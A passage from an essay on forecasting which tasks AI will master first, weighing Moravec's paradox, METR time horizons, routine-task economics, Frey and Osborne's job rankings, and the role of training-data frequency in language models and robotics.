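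This is a good objection to the paradox as a general law, but a weaker one to the paradox as a forecasting rule. Forecasters care about tasks that machines can't do yet, so they are right to leave out noughts and crosses and multiplication. That leaves football, towels, share prices and ancient scripts, and the rule predicts that machines will master the ones people find easy after the ones people find hard. The ten milestones from the 2016 survey provide a rough test. On a strict reading, the tasks still outstanding after the mathematics include laundry and Lego, which most adults can manage, but also the 5 km race and the Top 40 song, which almost nobody can. Predicting that the hardest tasks would come first would have worked little better than predicting the reverse.

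Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that Moravec admired solved problems such as stacking blocks in small worlds with complete rules, and failed outside them. Narayanan suspects that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to acquire, because human reasoning depends on everything else the brain has learned. He described AI reasoning in open-ended fields such as law and scientific research as still very much unsolved. Within the year, AI progress had made that judgement out of date for mathematics. His distinction between closed and open fields has held up better, since mathematics, like chess, has complete rules.

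His most damaging example is vision. Seeing is as old as moving, and selection has acted on it just as strongly, so Moravec's argument implies that both should be among the last abilities to be automated. Yet object recognition improved sharply in about 2012, and Narayanan notes that most of the scientific ideas behind the advance already existed when Moravec published his book. Robotic hands have not had a comparable breakthrough. Erdil can account for the difference because he also expects earlier automation where AI can train on far more data than a person sees in a lifetime, and there are vastly more photographs than recordings of robots at work. But that explanation depends on the amount of data rather than on evolutionary age.

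Two points still hold. A task isn't necessarily easy for machines just because any adult can do it, and skilled physical work has lagged behind work with symbols since the 1960s. Narayanan would not rely even on that pattern continuing, since robotics could have a sudden breakthrough, as computer vision did.

### Difficulty in hours

The arguments so far use "hard" loosely, but METR measures it as the time a skilled person needs to finish a task. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, then gave AI models the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of around 110 minutes, and the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

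To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h/t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR found an average β of roughly 0.6 on its tasks. With that value, a model with a two-hour horizon has a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task, 35% for a four-hour task and 14% for a sixteen-hour task. If β were zero, the time a person needs would not help predict which tasks the model could do.

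A likely reason for the pattern is that longer software tasks have more steps, and a mistake at any of them can spoil the result. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) develops this idea. If the risk of failure is the same for each minute a human would need to do the task, the success rate halves each time the task gets longer by one horizon. A model with a two-hour horizon would then succeed on 25% of four-hour tasks, somewhat below the 35% from METR's curve.

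How long a task takes people predicts a model's average success much better than its success on any one task. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives results for GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest, so something other than length decided most of these cases.

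Length also matters less in some ranges than in others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty for AI hardly rises as human time goes from two to 30 minutes, then rises at a nearly constant rate. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. AI should also become able to do five-minute and 25-minute software tasks at about the same time.

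The human timings are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the typical spread between people moves the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that makes every task look twice as long doesn't change their order, so the ranking is more reliable than the horizons. The ranking could still be wrong if the error affects some tasks more than others, for example if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data.

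By early 2026 the best models could complete nearly all the tasks used to test them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR added much longer tasks in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

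### The same hour in different fields

Those results come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to nine existing benchmarks, including ones for science questions, mathematics contests, computer use and driving. The best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science and mathematics. Their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or one to two minutes, for operating a computer through its screen or a web browser.

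Ranking tasks by how long they take people would have put tasks from different fields in the wrong order. In early 2025, a model was more likely to finish a programming task that takes a person an hour than one that takes ten minutes of clicking through menus and forms. *Where's my ten minute AGI* reports that on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer chores, people took a median of about 112 seconds and succeeded 73% of the time, while the best AI systems scored a little over 40%.

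Rates of improvement also differed. Horizons on computer use were about two years behind those in software but were doubling about as fast. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, compared with three months for contest mathematics, so driving was falling further behind.

In some fields, length barely predicted difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its score would fall below 50% only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. According to METR, a question about a long video does not need many more steps than a question about a short one. On a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the amount the client had paid also did not significantly predict whether OpenAI's model o1 could do the work.

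The measurements suggest a better way to compare tasks from different fields. Start from how far models have got in each field and count the doublings still needed:

months to wait = doubling time × log₂(t/h)

Suppose the time horizons for software and computer use both double every four months, starting from 100 minutes and two minutes. A ten-hour software task is then 2.6 doublings away, or about ten months. A ten-minute computer chore is 2.3 doublings away, or about nine months. The two should arrive almost together, although the software task takes a person sixty times as long. METR's central estimate for software passed ten hours in February 2026, about eleven months after the first measurements, which fits this schedule.

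The method needs human timings and a horizon for every field, and many fields have neither. METR had to estimate how long people would take on several of the nine benchmarks. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on inferring human completion times from models' scores, warns that such estimates become more fragile as tasks become more varied and open-ended. METR also notes that the benchmarks barely test the main skills of managers and nurses, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

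### One second of thought

In 2016 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng proposed a much simpler rule in the Harvard Business Review. If a typical person could do a mental task with less than a second of thought, he wrote, AI could probably automate it now or in the near future. This rule puts the quickest tasks first, including the effortless perception that Moravec had put last. Ng was writing four years after the advance in vision, by which time computers routinely recognised faces, once a standard example of what they couldn't do.

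Ng's rule is METR's measure with the horizon fixed at one second. Going from one second to a 40-hour working week takes about 17 doublings. Spread over the ten years to November 2026, that is one doubling every seven months, the same as METR's long-run figure. The match is partly luck, because Ng offered a rule of thumb about a wider range of mental work.

Tasks that are harder for people are not always harder for AI. In OSWorld, 75% of the failed attempts examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks, though a person can find and click a button in about a second. Erdil notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer complex questions about them reasonably well, while a person would need several hours just to read that much.

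Human difficulty is most useful for ordering tasks within one field when the longer tasks have more steps and take many times as long. A forecaster can be fairly confident that AI will fix a one-hour software bug before it completes a one-month software project. Erdil's measure, the spread between people, is a weaker guide, but it can be used for trades such as plumbing, for which nobody has measured a horizon. Neither measure works well when success is a matter of judgement. In METR's November 2026 tests, models also had to score philosophical arguments, which takes a person far less than a working week, and they did it worse than people.

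## Ranking tasks by whether they follow rules

Economists who study automation usually rank tasks by whether anyone could write down instructions for them. By this ranking, machines should take over routine work first, because it follows such instructions, and creative work last. Making a friend laugh is easy for many people but comes late in the ranking, long after adding up a column of figures, which people find tedious.

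### Routine and nonroutine work

*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) gave the rule its standard form. It classifies the tasks that make up a job as routine or nonroutine, and as manual or cognitive. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Move a windscreen into place on an assembly line | Drive through city traffic |
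| Cognitive | Do a bookkeeper's calculations | Solve a new kind of problem |

They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks, both cognitive and manual, and to make people more productive at nonroutine cognitive tasks. They expected little effect either way on nonroutine manual tasks.

Their reasoning rested on how programmers worked. They traced computers back to the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns by following holes punched in cards. They argued that modern computers, though much faster, still carry out stored instructions that specify what to do in every situation. A programmer therefore has to be able to say what should happen in a situation before writing the instruction for it.

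The authors then modelled what happens as computers get cheaper:

output = (routine labour + computers)^(1−β) × (nonroutine labour)^β

Here β is the share of income that goes to nonroutine work. The model adds computers and routine labour together because they can do the same work, so a unit of routine work can't cost more than the computer that would replace it. Nonroutine labour multiplies that total, so it becomes more valuable as routine work gets cheaper and more plentiful. If β is one half and the price of computing halves, pay per unit of routine work also halves, while pay per unit of nonroutine work doubles. Some people therefore move from routine to nonroutine work.

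American employment shifted in this direction. Autor and colleagues combined government descriptions of jobs with employment records from 1960 to 1998, and scored each kind of task so that its average in 1960 was 50. Between 1970 and 1998, the score fell by 8.7 points for routine cognitive work and by 4.3 for routine manual work. It rose by 6.8 points for analytic work and by 11.5 for managing and communicating. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before most workplaces had computers.

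Industries that did more routine work in 1960 tended to use more computers in 1997. An industry whose share of routine work was ten percentage points higher than another's tended to rank about 19 percentile points higher in computer use. But routine share explained only about a tenth of the variation among the 140 industries, so it predicted any single industry's computer use poorly. These results also concern the work that employers gave to computers, so they test the order of capability only indirectly, through the order of use.

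### Skills that people can't explain

Many everyday tasks are nonroutine because people don't know how they do them. Autor and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was driving, which nobody can learn from the theory of the motor car alone. The economists add the example of reading scrawled handwriting on a cheque.

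Levy and Murnane returned to driving in a 2004 book. Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, quote their argument about turning left across oncoming traffic. A driver making that turn has to weigh so many things at once that Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules". In 2010, Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

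Levy and Murnane were right that programmers would not write out all the rules. Developers instead collected vast amounts of data on how people drive and used it to predict what a person would do, as Frey and Osborne explained in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, a decade after their first paper. But this did not quickly put drivers out of work. In 2023 most self-driving vehicles were still in harbours, mines and warehouses, where engineers can control the surroundings, although companies were testing robotaxis in cities from San Francisco to Shenzhen. A forecast that automated driving would arrive late would therefore have held up much better than one that ruled it out.

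### How Frey and Osborne ranked 702 jobs

By 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist, and Michael Osborne, a machine-learning researcher, thought the routine rule was out of date. They argued that machines could take over almost any nonroutine task for which there was enough data, unless it ran into one of three bottlenecks: perception and manipulation, creative intelligence, or social intelligence. They used this idea to rank jobs in four steps.

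1. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations by hand. An occupation got a 1 if they thought computers could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and a 0 otherwise. They chose the occupations they felt surest about, and gave 37 of them a 1 and 33 a 0.
2. They described every occupation with nine numbers from a US Department of Labor database. Three covered manipulation (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two covered creativity (originality and knowledge of the fine arts), and four covered social skills (perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others).
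3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to predict the labels from the nine numbers. It gives an occupation a score f, which is higher the more the occupation resembles those labelled 1, and converts the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−f)). A score of zero gives 50%, a score of 2 gives 88%, and a score of −3 gives about 5%.
4. They applied the classifier to all 702 occupations for which they had data.

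The best-known result in "The Future of Employment" was that 47% of American employment was in occupations with at least a 70% probability of being automatable. The paper did not forecast how many of these jobs would disappear, or when, beyond "perhaps a decade or two". But it suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with the highest first, so its list is a forecast of the order in which occupations would be automated.

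| Occupation | Hand label | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | None | 3.8% |
| Fine artists | None | 4.2% |
| Mathematicians | None | 4.7% |
| Laundry and dry-cleaning workers | None | 71% |
| Heavy truck drivers | None | 79% |
| Taxi drivers | Automatable | 89% |
| Waiters and waitresses | Not automatable | 94% |
| Cashiers | Automatable | 97% |

Nobody can score this forecast strictly, because a job counts as automated only when machines can do every task in it. But if we judge each job by its main task instead, the list has the same errors as the 2016 survey. It places laundry far ahead of writing, and it places mathematics near the end.

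### Where the assumption about creativity came in

Frey and Osborne's classifier estimated the probabilities for writers, fine artists and mathematicians from other jobs that they had labelled. Their assumption that creativity was a bottleneck to automation entered earlier, in two places. They included originality and fine arts among the nine features, and they labelled fashion designers, landscape architects and physicists as not automatable. From examples like these, the classifier learned to rate jobs that involve original work, including writing, as unlikely to be automated.

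Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the labelled jobs and having it predict the other half, repeating this a hundred times with different halves. On average, it correctly ordered 89% of pairs in which one job was labelled automatable and the other was not. That is a very good score, but the researchers' own opinions determined which order counted as correct, so the classifier would have scored just as well if they had been consistently wrong about creativity.

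Frey and Osborne based that opinion on the difficulty of defining artistic value. They thought computers could already produce novelty easily, and mentioned a drawing program whose work galleries had exhibited. But somebody would have to state what makes a work good clearly enough to put it into a program, and people disagree about this and change their minds over time. Frey and Osborne therefore no longer assumed that automating driving and translation required written rules, but they still assumed this for art.

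Manipulation, the paper's other main obstacle to automation, had much less influence on its ranking. Occupations in the high-risk group needed more manual dexterity on average than those in the low-risk group (36 against 22) but less originality (32 against 51). The paper gave people who sew by hand a 99% probability of automation and roofers 90%. Yet it also predicted that robots were unlikely to match human perception and handling within a decade or two, which was a better guide to the order in which capabilities would arrive than its table of probabilities.

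The classifier could also override the researchers' labels. They had marked waiters as not automatable, but waiters' nine numbers resembled those of jobs marked automatable, so the classifier gave waiters a 94% probability of automation. Frey and Osborne regarded such disagreements as a way to correct mistaken labels, but for waiters the original label looks more accurate.

### Learning from examples

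The routine rule failed because people no longer have to write the rules a program follows. A language model learns to write during pretraining, from texts that don't have to explain how their authors wrote them. Models can also learn what people value without an explanation. A reader who can't say why one joke is funnier than another can still choose the funnier one, and reinforcement learning then adjusts the model towards jokes like it. Polanyi's point is still true, but people can now use examples to teach a machine what they can't put into words.

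Frey and Osborne had come close to predicting this. In 2013 they wrote that to make a subtle joke, a computer would need a database as rich as human knowledge and a way to test how subtle the joke was. In their reappraisal ten years later, they wrote that both now existed.

In the reappraisal, Frey and Osborne also conceded that AI could now do many social tasks remotely, and creative tasks that recombine existing ideas. They thought it might write another Batman plot, though a dull one without human help. They argued that it could not write Ingmar Bergman's film *The Seventh Seal*, because training needs a target and nobody can specify one for something entirely new. They asked what instruction Marcel Duchamp could have given a machine to get *Fountain*, the urinal he presented as art. They also suspected that language models were already close to their limits, and expected all three bottlenecks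 to remain for the foreseeable future.

Models have since gone well beyond those supposed limits. Mathematicians were among the safest occupations on the 2013 list, but in November 2026, as MoveTheNeedle.news reported, Levent Alpöge and the model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The argument about targets has held up better than the forecast. Even an entirely new proof has a clear target, because a program can check whether it is correct, whereas no program can check whether a urinal is art. So a task's originality is a poor guide to when machines will do it, unless success is also hard to define.

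### Exposure and actual use

After ChatGPT appeared, economists began to rank jobs by "exposure", meaning how much of the work a language model could help with. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania published the best-known measure in 2023. They counted a task as exposed if a model could at least halve the time it took without lowering the quality. The Bulwark's *Maybe AI Isn’t Coming for Everyone’s Job After All* reports that they found AI could affect some tasks in 80% of jobs, and half or more of the work in about 20%. White-collar professionals were more exposed than less skilled workers.

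The 2023 ranking reversed much of Frey and Osborne's 2013 order, although both began with judgements about which tasks a computer could do. The New Statesman complained that a paper on ChatGPT-era automation, published around the release of GPT-4, used the same faulty prediction techniques as Frey and Osborne. The reversal gives that complaint some support. Each ranking may partly reflect the technology that had recently impressed the people who made it, which was self-driving cars in 2013 and ChatGPT in 2023.

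Exposure also doesn't show how soon work will change. If half the work in a fifth of jobs were exposed, and those jobs had average hours, that alone would be a tenth of all working time. By the estimate Todd used, AI assisted with 5.7% of working hours at the end of 2025. People have taken up AI faster outside work. In a 2026 survey of 9,000 people in eight countries, 49% used AI at least weekly, up 13 percentage points in a year, and 25% used it daily (Wendel 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*).

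So far AI seems to have changed jobs more than it has removed them. The reappraisal cites one study in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 56% faster, and another in which customer-service agents became 14% more productive. Beginners gained the most in both studies. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (November 2026) likewise argues that AI is set to take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves.

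Gioino (2026), in *Creative class guru Richard Florida confronts 189k job wipeout*, reports that New York has lost a quarter of its film jobs. AI could be a cause, but film employment also depends on studio budgets and where companies choose to shoot. Richard Florida, who studies cities, expects AI to take "grind-out jobs" and spare the creative class, a prediction close to the old rule.

### Making music and finding listeners

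Defenders of that rule can reply that producing creative work is not the same as producing work people want. Frey and Osborne themselves defined creativity as making things that are new and valuable. Music is a good test because streaming services count both the tracks they receive and the tracks people play.

The streaming service Deezer received more than 30,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in September 2025, 28% of all the music delivered to it, according to its *28% of all music delivered to streaming is now fully AI-generated* (2025). By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. But these tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams, according to Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). Up to 85% of their streams in 2025 were fraudulent, typically an attempt to collect royalties without real listeners. If that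 rate still held, genuine plays of AI music would be less than half a percent of all streams.

AI music's low share of streams doesn't show that listeners dislike how it sounds. Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, and Deezer's *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music* (2026) attributes the low share to the company's own measures. Streams also include decades of older music, while uploads are all new, so even a popular kind of new track would have a much smaller share of streams than of uploads.

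Other evidence suggests many people can't hear the difference between AI and human music. In a blind test with two AI songs and one human song, 97% of participants failed to tell them apart. Nearly 57% of people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists, while 74% of streaming users in the survey believed they had none. But 41% of users wanted to filter out AI music. Those listeners value a song partly because a person made it, so a better model can't give them everything they want from a song.

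Machines could therefore make passable music long before they could attract much of an audience. The rule that AI will master creative work last is a better forecast of what people will choose to listen to than of what AI can produce, which is what Frey and Osborne's list was about.

### Why some routine work remains

The other half of the rule, that routine work is automated first, has not always held in offices either. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation and payroll clerks 97%, yet firms still employ both. One reason is that ordinary software took over the calculations long ago, and the remaining work includes cases that don't fit the instructions, such as an invoice with two different totals. Autor and colleagues had classed responding to discrepancies as nonroutine, so a job can look routine even when much of the work left in it is not.

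Language models can handle many of these odd cases, but they make mistakes, and routine work often has to be right every time. Suppose a model prepares 500 payslips and has a 99% chance of getting each one right. It will make about five mistakes, and the chance that all 500 are correct is less than 1%. If nobody knows which ones are wrong, a clerk has to check them all, which may take nearly as long as preparing them.

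An illustrator can work with a far less reliable model than a payroll department can. If each picture has a 30% chance of being good enough, ten pictures have a 97% chance of including at least one good one, and the illustrator can find it at a glance. The same kind of model can therefore be useful for illustration years before it can be trusted with payroll, even though only payroll has written rules.

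Automation depends on how serious mistakes are as well as how often they happen. Frey and Osborne pointed out that people can delete a bad image or correct an invented reference, but can't reverse a fatal car crash. They therefore expected companies to automate low-stakes work first, even within a single kind of task. Amazon, for example, used AI to negotiate better terms with its smaller suppliers, but kept human account managers for large brands such as Nestlé.

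## How the supply of training data sets the order

Current models learn largely by predicting recorded data, so the abilities that people have recorded most should come first. People had put an enormous amount of writing online long before anyone trained a language model, but almost nobody had recorded the motor commands that make a robot fold a towel. This difference has nothing to do with how hard people find writing an essay or folding a towel, or whether anyone could write down the rules for either.

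### Common skills first

Pretraining reduces a model's average error over all its training data. Suppose one skill improves one prediction in a hundred and another improves one in a million, each by the same amount. The first reduces the average error 10,000 times as much, so the model learns it much sooner.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned this idea into a formula. They assume that a model's ability consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, each of which the model either has or lacks, and that training adds them in order of how often they help. The share of examples that call for the k-th most common skill is

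p(k) = k^−(α+1) / Z

Here α sets how steeply skills become rarer, and Z makes the shares add up to one. The paper also assumes that a model acquires a skill once its training data contains τ examples that use it, so skill k needs τ/p(k) training examples in total.

The table sets α to 0.4, as they did in one experiment, and uses an invented threshold of 1,000 examples.

| Skill's rank | Share of examples that use it | Training examples needed |
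|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 3,100 |
| 10 | 1.3% | 78,000 |
| 100 | 0.05% | 2 million |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 49 million |

Reaching a skill ten times further down the list takes 25 times as much data. The model learns the first 61 skills from one million examples and the first 320 from ten million. Michaud and colleagues point out that anyone who could estimate how often a skill helps with prediction could use the formula to forecast future capabilities.

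"The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" describes an experiment in which small networks were trained on 500 puzzles, some of which appeared far more often than others. Each puzzle was to determine whether the number of 1s at three particular places in a string of 100 ones and zeros was odd or even. The networks learned the puzzles roughly in order of frequency. A network could not do a given puzzle at all until it had enough data, but the average error over all 500 fell smoothly, so a smooth overall trend can hide a series of sudden gains in individual abilities.

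The evidence from real language models is less clear. "The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling" sorted 10,000 of a small model's predictions into groups that seemed to rely on the same skill. Its theory implied that group sizes should fall off with a slope of about −1.08, but the measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. Most individual predictions also improved gradually across several model sizes instead of all at once. Either most predictions draw on several skills, or skills are not separate things. The formula also treats skills as independent, so it would be wrong about when a common skill arrives if that skill builds on a rare one.

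*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) proposes a rival, the Domino model, in which error falls equally fast with more training and with larger models. The paper finds that the Domino model fits published measurements somewhat better, but this model also assumes that some skills occur more often than others.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues ran a stronger test in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026). They planted two invented tasks in ordinary training text, so they knew exactly how common each one was. One task was to learn a hidden ranking of 100 arbitrary symbols, and the other was to add symbols in arithmetic that wraps round, like the hours on a clock. The tasks' frequency ranged from about a thousand examples in every batch of text to one example every ten batches. The models had between 4 million and 4 billion adjustable numbers. They learned the more common tasks first, and only the larger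 models learned the rare ones.

They traced this to interference. In a small model, adjustments for common material overwrite what the model has just learned about a rare task before the task comes up again. When they kept the total number of examples the same but bunched them with longer gaps between bunches, models learned the task less well. So a task's frequency largely sets when a model learns it, and the model's size helps determine how many of the rarer tasks it learns. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the same idea in a formula for training when text is scarce, in which model size and the amount of unrepeated data together limit how many skills a model can learn.

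### Counting pictures

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues looked for this pattern in models trained on captioned pictures in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024). They counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as goldfish and brushing teeth, appeared in five training datasets, and compared the counts with how well 34 models recognised or drew them. The table gives recognition accuracy for two of the models.

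| Appearances in training | Model trained on 3 million pictures | Model trained on 400 million pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 60% |
| 1 to 10 | 14% | 59% |
| 10 to 100 | 20% | 62% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 33% | 68% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 44% | 77% |

Once a concept had appeared at all, the first model gained about ten percentage points each time the concept became ten times as common, and the second gained about six. Each further gain of the same size therefore required ten times as many pictures of the concept. The trend held when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the test pictures. It also held for a collection that contained only artificial pictures.

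A shortage of one kind of example matters less when related examples are plentiful. The second model recognised 60% of pictures of concepts that it had apparently never seen. According to the paper, some of that reflects counting errors. But a model trained on 400 million pictures has probably learned enough about birds in general to help it recognise an unfamiliar species. On 290 of the rarest concepts, such as the wormsnake, one OpenAI model scored 30 points lower than on a standard test. For the best model tested, the gap was under 12 points.

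### The same task in common and rare versions

A rare concept may also be harder to recognise, so counting pictures does not fully separate frequency from difficulty. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) addressed this by giving GPT-4 pairs of tasks that were similar in difficulty but differed in how common they were.

| Common version | Accuracy | Rare version | Accuracy |
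|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a cipher that shifts letters by three | 76% | Decode a cipher that shifts letters by two | 2% |
| Sort words alphabetically | 80% | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Join the first letters of seven words | 76% | Join the second letters of seven words | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 0% |

In shift ciphers, a shift of three is common because Julius Caesar used it, and the formula "multiply by 9/5 and add 32" is common because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. In a sample of web text, alphabetical order appeared about 150 times as often as reverse alphabetical order. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common, and GPT-4 sorted them almost equally well both ways, at 82% and 80%. Ranking tasks by how hard they are for humans, or by whether they follow rules, would have put both versions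 of each task side by side.

A year later much of the gap had closed. OpenAI's o1 had extra training in reasoning through reinforcement learning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, found that o1 joined first letters correctly 100% of the time and second letters 99.9% of the time. The difference returned when they made the tasks harder, for example by asking for lists in which every word began with "i". o1 also wrote out far more reasoning for the rare ciphers and acronyms than for the common ones, even where its accuracy was the same.

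The effect of pretraining itself persists. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tested six models that had only been pretrained on whether sentences were grammatical. For one kind of passive sentence, accuracy fell from 91% with common words to 76% with extremely rare ones, though the grammar was the same. A forecaster who counted web pages in 2023 could have predicted which version of each task GPT-4 would do better, but for the simple tasks that advantage lasted only about a year.

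### Words on record, movements off it

To learn a movement by imitation, a robot needs to know what its cameras saw and what its motors did at each moment. Companies usually collect such data by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through a task by remote control, over and over. The roboticist Ken Goldberg compared the results with the data behind chatbots. Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, reasoned in three steps:

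1. A person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large model.
2. The largest reported set of teleoperation data held about one year of robot activity, and many robots had produced it in under a year.
3. At that rate, a robot data set of the same size would take 100,000 years to collect.

The 100,000-year figure depends on how one converts text into reading time. *The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) assumes a reading speed of 300 words a minute and 1.3 tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, per word. It estimates 100 million hours of reading, or 20,000 years at nearly 14 hours a day. At the same speed, 100,000 years of nonstop reading would cover about 20 trillion tokens. The fivefold difference between the two estimates hardly matters when the robot data amounts to one year.

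The calculation's more important assumptions are that an hour of reading is equal to an hour of robot movement, that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, and that the rate of collection stays fixed. Goldberg expects general-purpose robots eventually, and did not mean 100,000 years as a forecast. He recommends putting robots to work on narrower jobs and saving the data they produce. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages.

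Data collection has already sped up. According to *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, the robot company Physical Intelligence gathered about 10,000 hours of data in a year for its first model. That is a little over one year of continuous recording, which matches Goldberg's starting point. According to IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics*, the data supplier Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours in a year. The amount of data researchers can share is still small. *RoboAtom* (2026) pooled 16 robot data sets and got 16,882 hours, less than two years, and 44% of that came from simulation.

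Recordings of people are far easier to obtain than recordings of robots. Goldberg estimates that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but software cannot yet recover precise finger movements from flat video. Companies now make their own recordings. The robot maker Sunday gives people sensor gloves to wear while they do housework, and by November 2025 it had recorded about 10 million household routines from more than 500 homes, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its competitor Figure is building a collection of human behaviour called Index. Figure's *Project Go-Big* describes a partnership with the property company Brookfield, which has over 100,000 homes where Figure can record. By September 2026, Index was growing by about 35 minutes of human experience every second, the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技 reported in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*.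 That is 2,100 years of recordings a year, so reaching Goldberg's 100,000 years would take about 48 years. These recordings contain no robot motor commands, however, so they help only if a robot can learn from human movement.

### Why robots ran before they folded

Simulation can replace recordings for some kinds of movement. A program calculates how a robot's body would respond to each command, and the robot's controller learns from graded attempts inside the program, where falls do no damage. This works when the simulated physics is close enough to reality. Goldberg reports that simulation works well for flying, walking and even backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects.

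A walking robot mostly has to manage its own weight and joints, which its makers can measure. A robot hand has to deal with friction that changes with microscopic details of a surface, and with materials that bend slightly under pressure. According to Goldberg, an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Cloth is especially difficult because it changes shape whenever the robot touches it, and its folds hide parts of it from view. Knowable Magazine describes a 2024 study in which a standard pick-and-place method scored 0.41 at folding a rectangle of cloth in half, where 1 is a perfect fold.

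Robots learned to balance from little recorded data. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a whole-body controller that learned from simulation and just over 1,000 hours of human motion. The controller replaced 109,504 lines of handwritten code. Moravec had grouped walking with handling objects, as evolutionarily old skills that would be hard to give machines. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected robots to handle laundry well before they could outrun people. Neither Moravec nor the researchers considered that engineers might be able to simulate walking but not the handling of objects.

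Recent tests suggest that a model trained mainly on text and pictures can work out how to move things by reasoning, without the robot data, but slowly and badly. *Roboclock* (2026) had Google's Gemini 4 Argon control a robot in 60 tasks that depended on timing. When the clock stopped while the model was thinking, it completed between 11% and 19% of them, depending on the difficulty level. With the clock running, it completed between 1.5% and 8%. Delay therefore explains some of the failures, but Gemini failed most of the tasks even with unlimited time to think. In *RoboTeam* (2026), agents running an OpenAI model steered simulated robot arms, and a typical task took them 3.5 hours even though each step was as simple as moving one cube. They spent 58% of that time thinking.

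### Household robots at the end of 2026

Until recently, companies mostly used videos to show what home robots could do. In one video, Figure's robot emptied and reloaded a dishwasher in 61 consecutive actions, but The Decoder's *Figure AI shows robot that really puts its hip into dishwasher duty* notes that the company gave no error rates. In 2026, both Figure and Sunday published results from counted trials.

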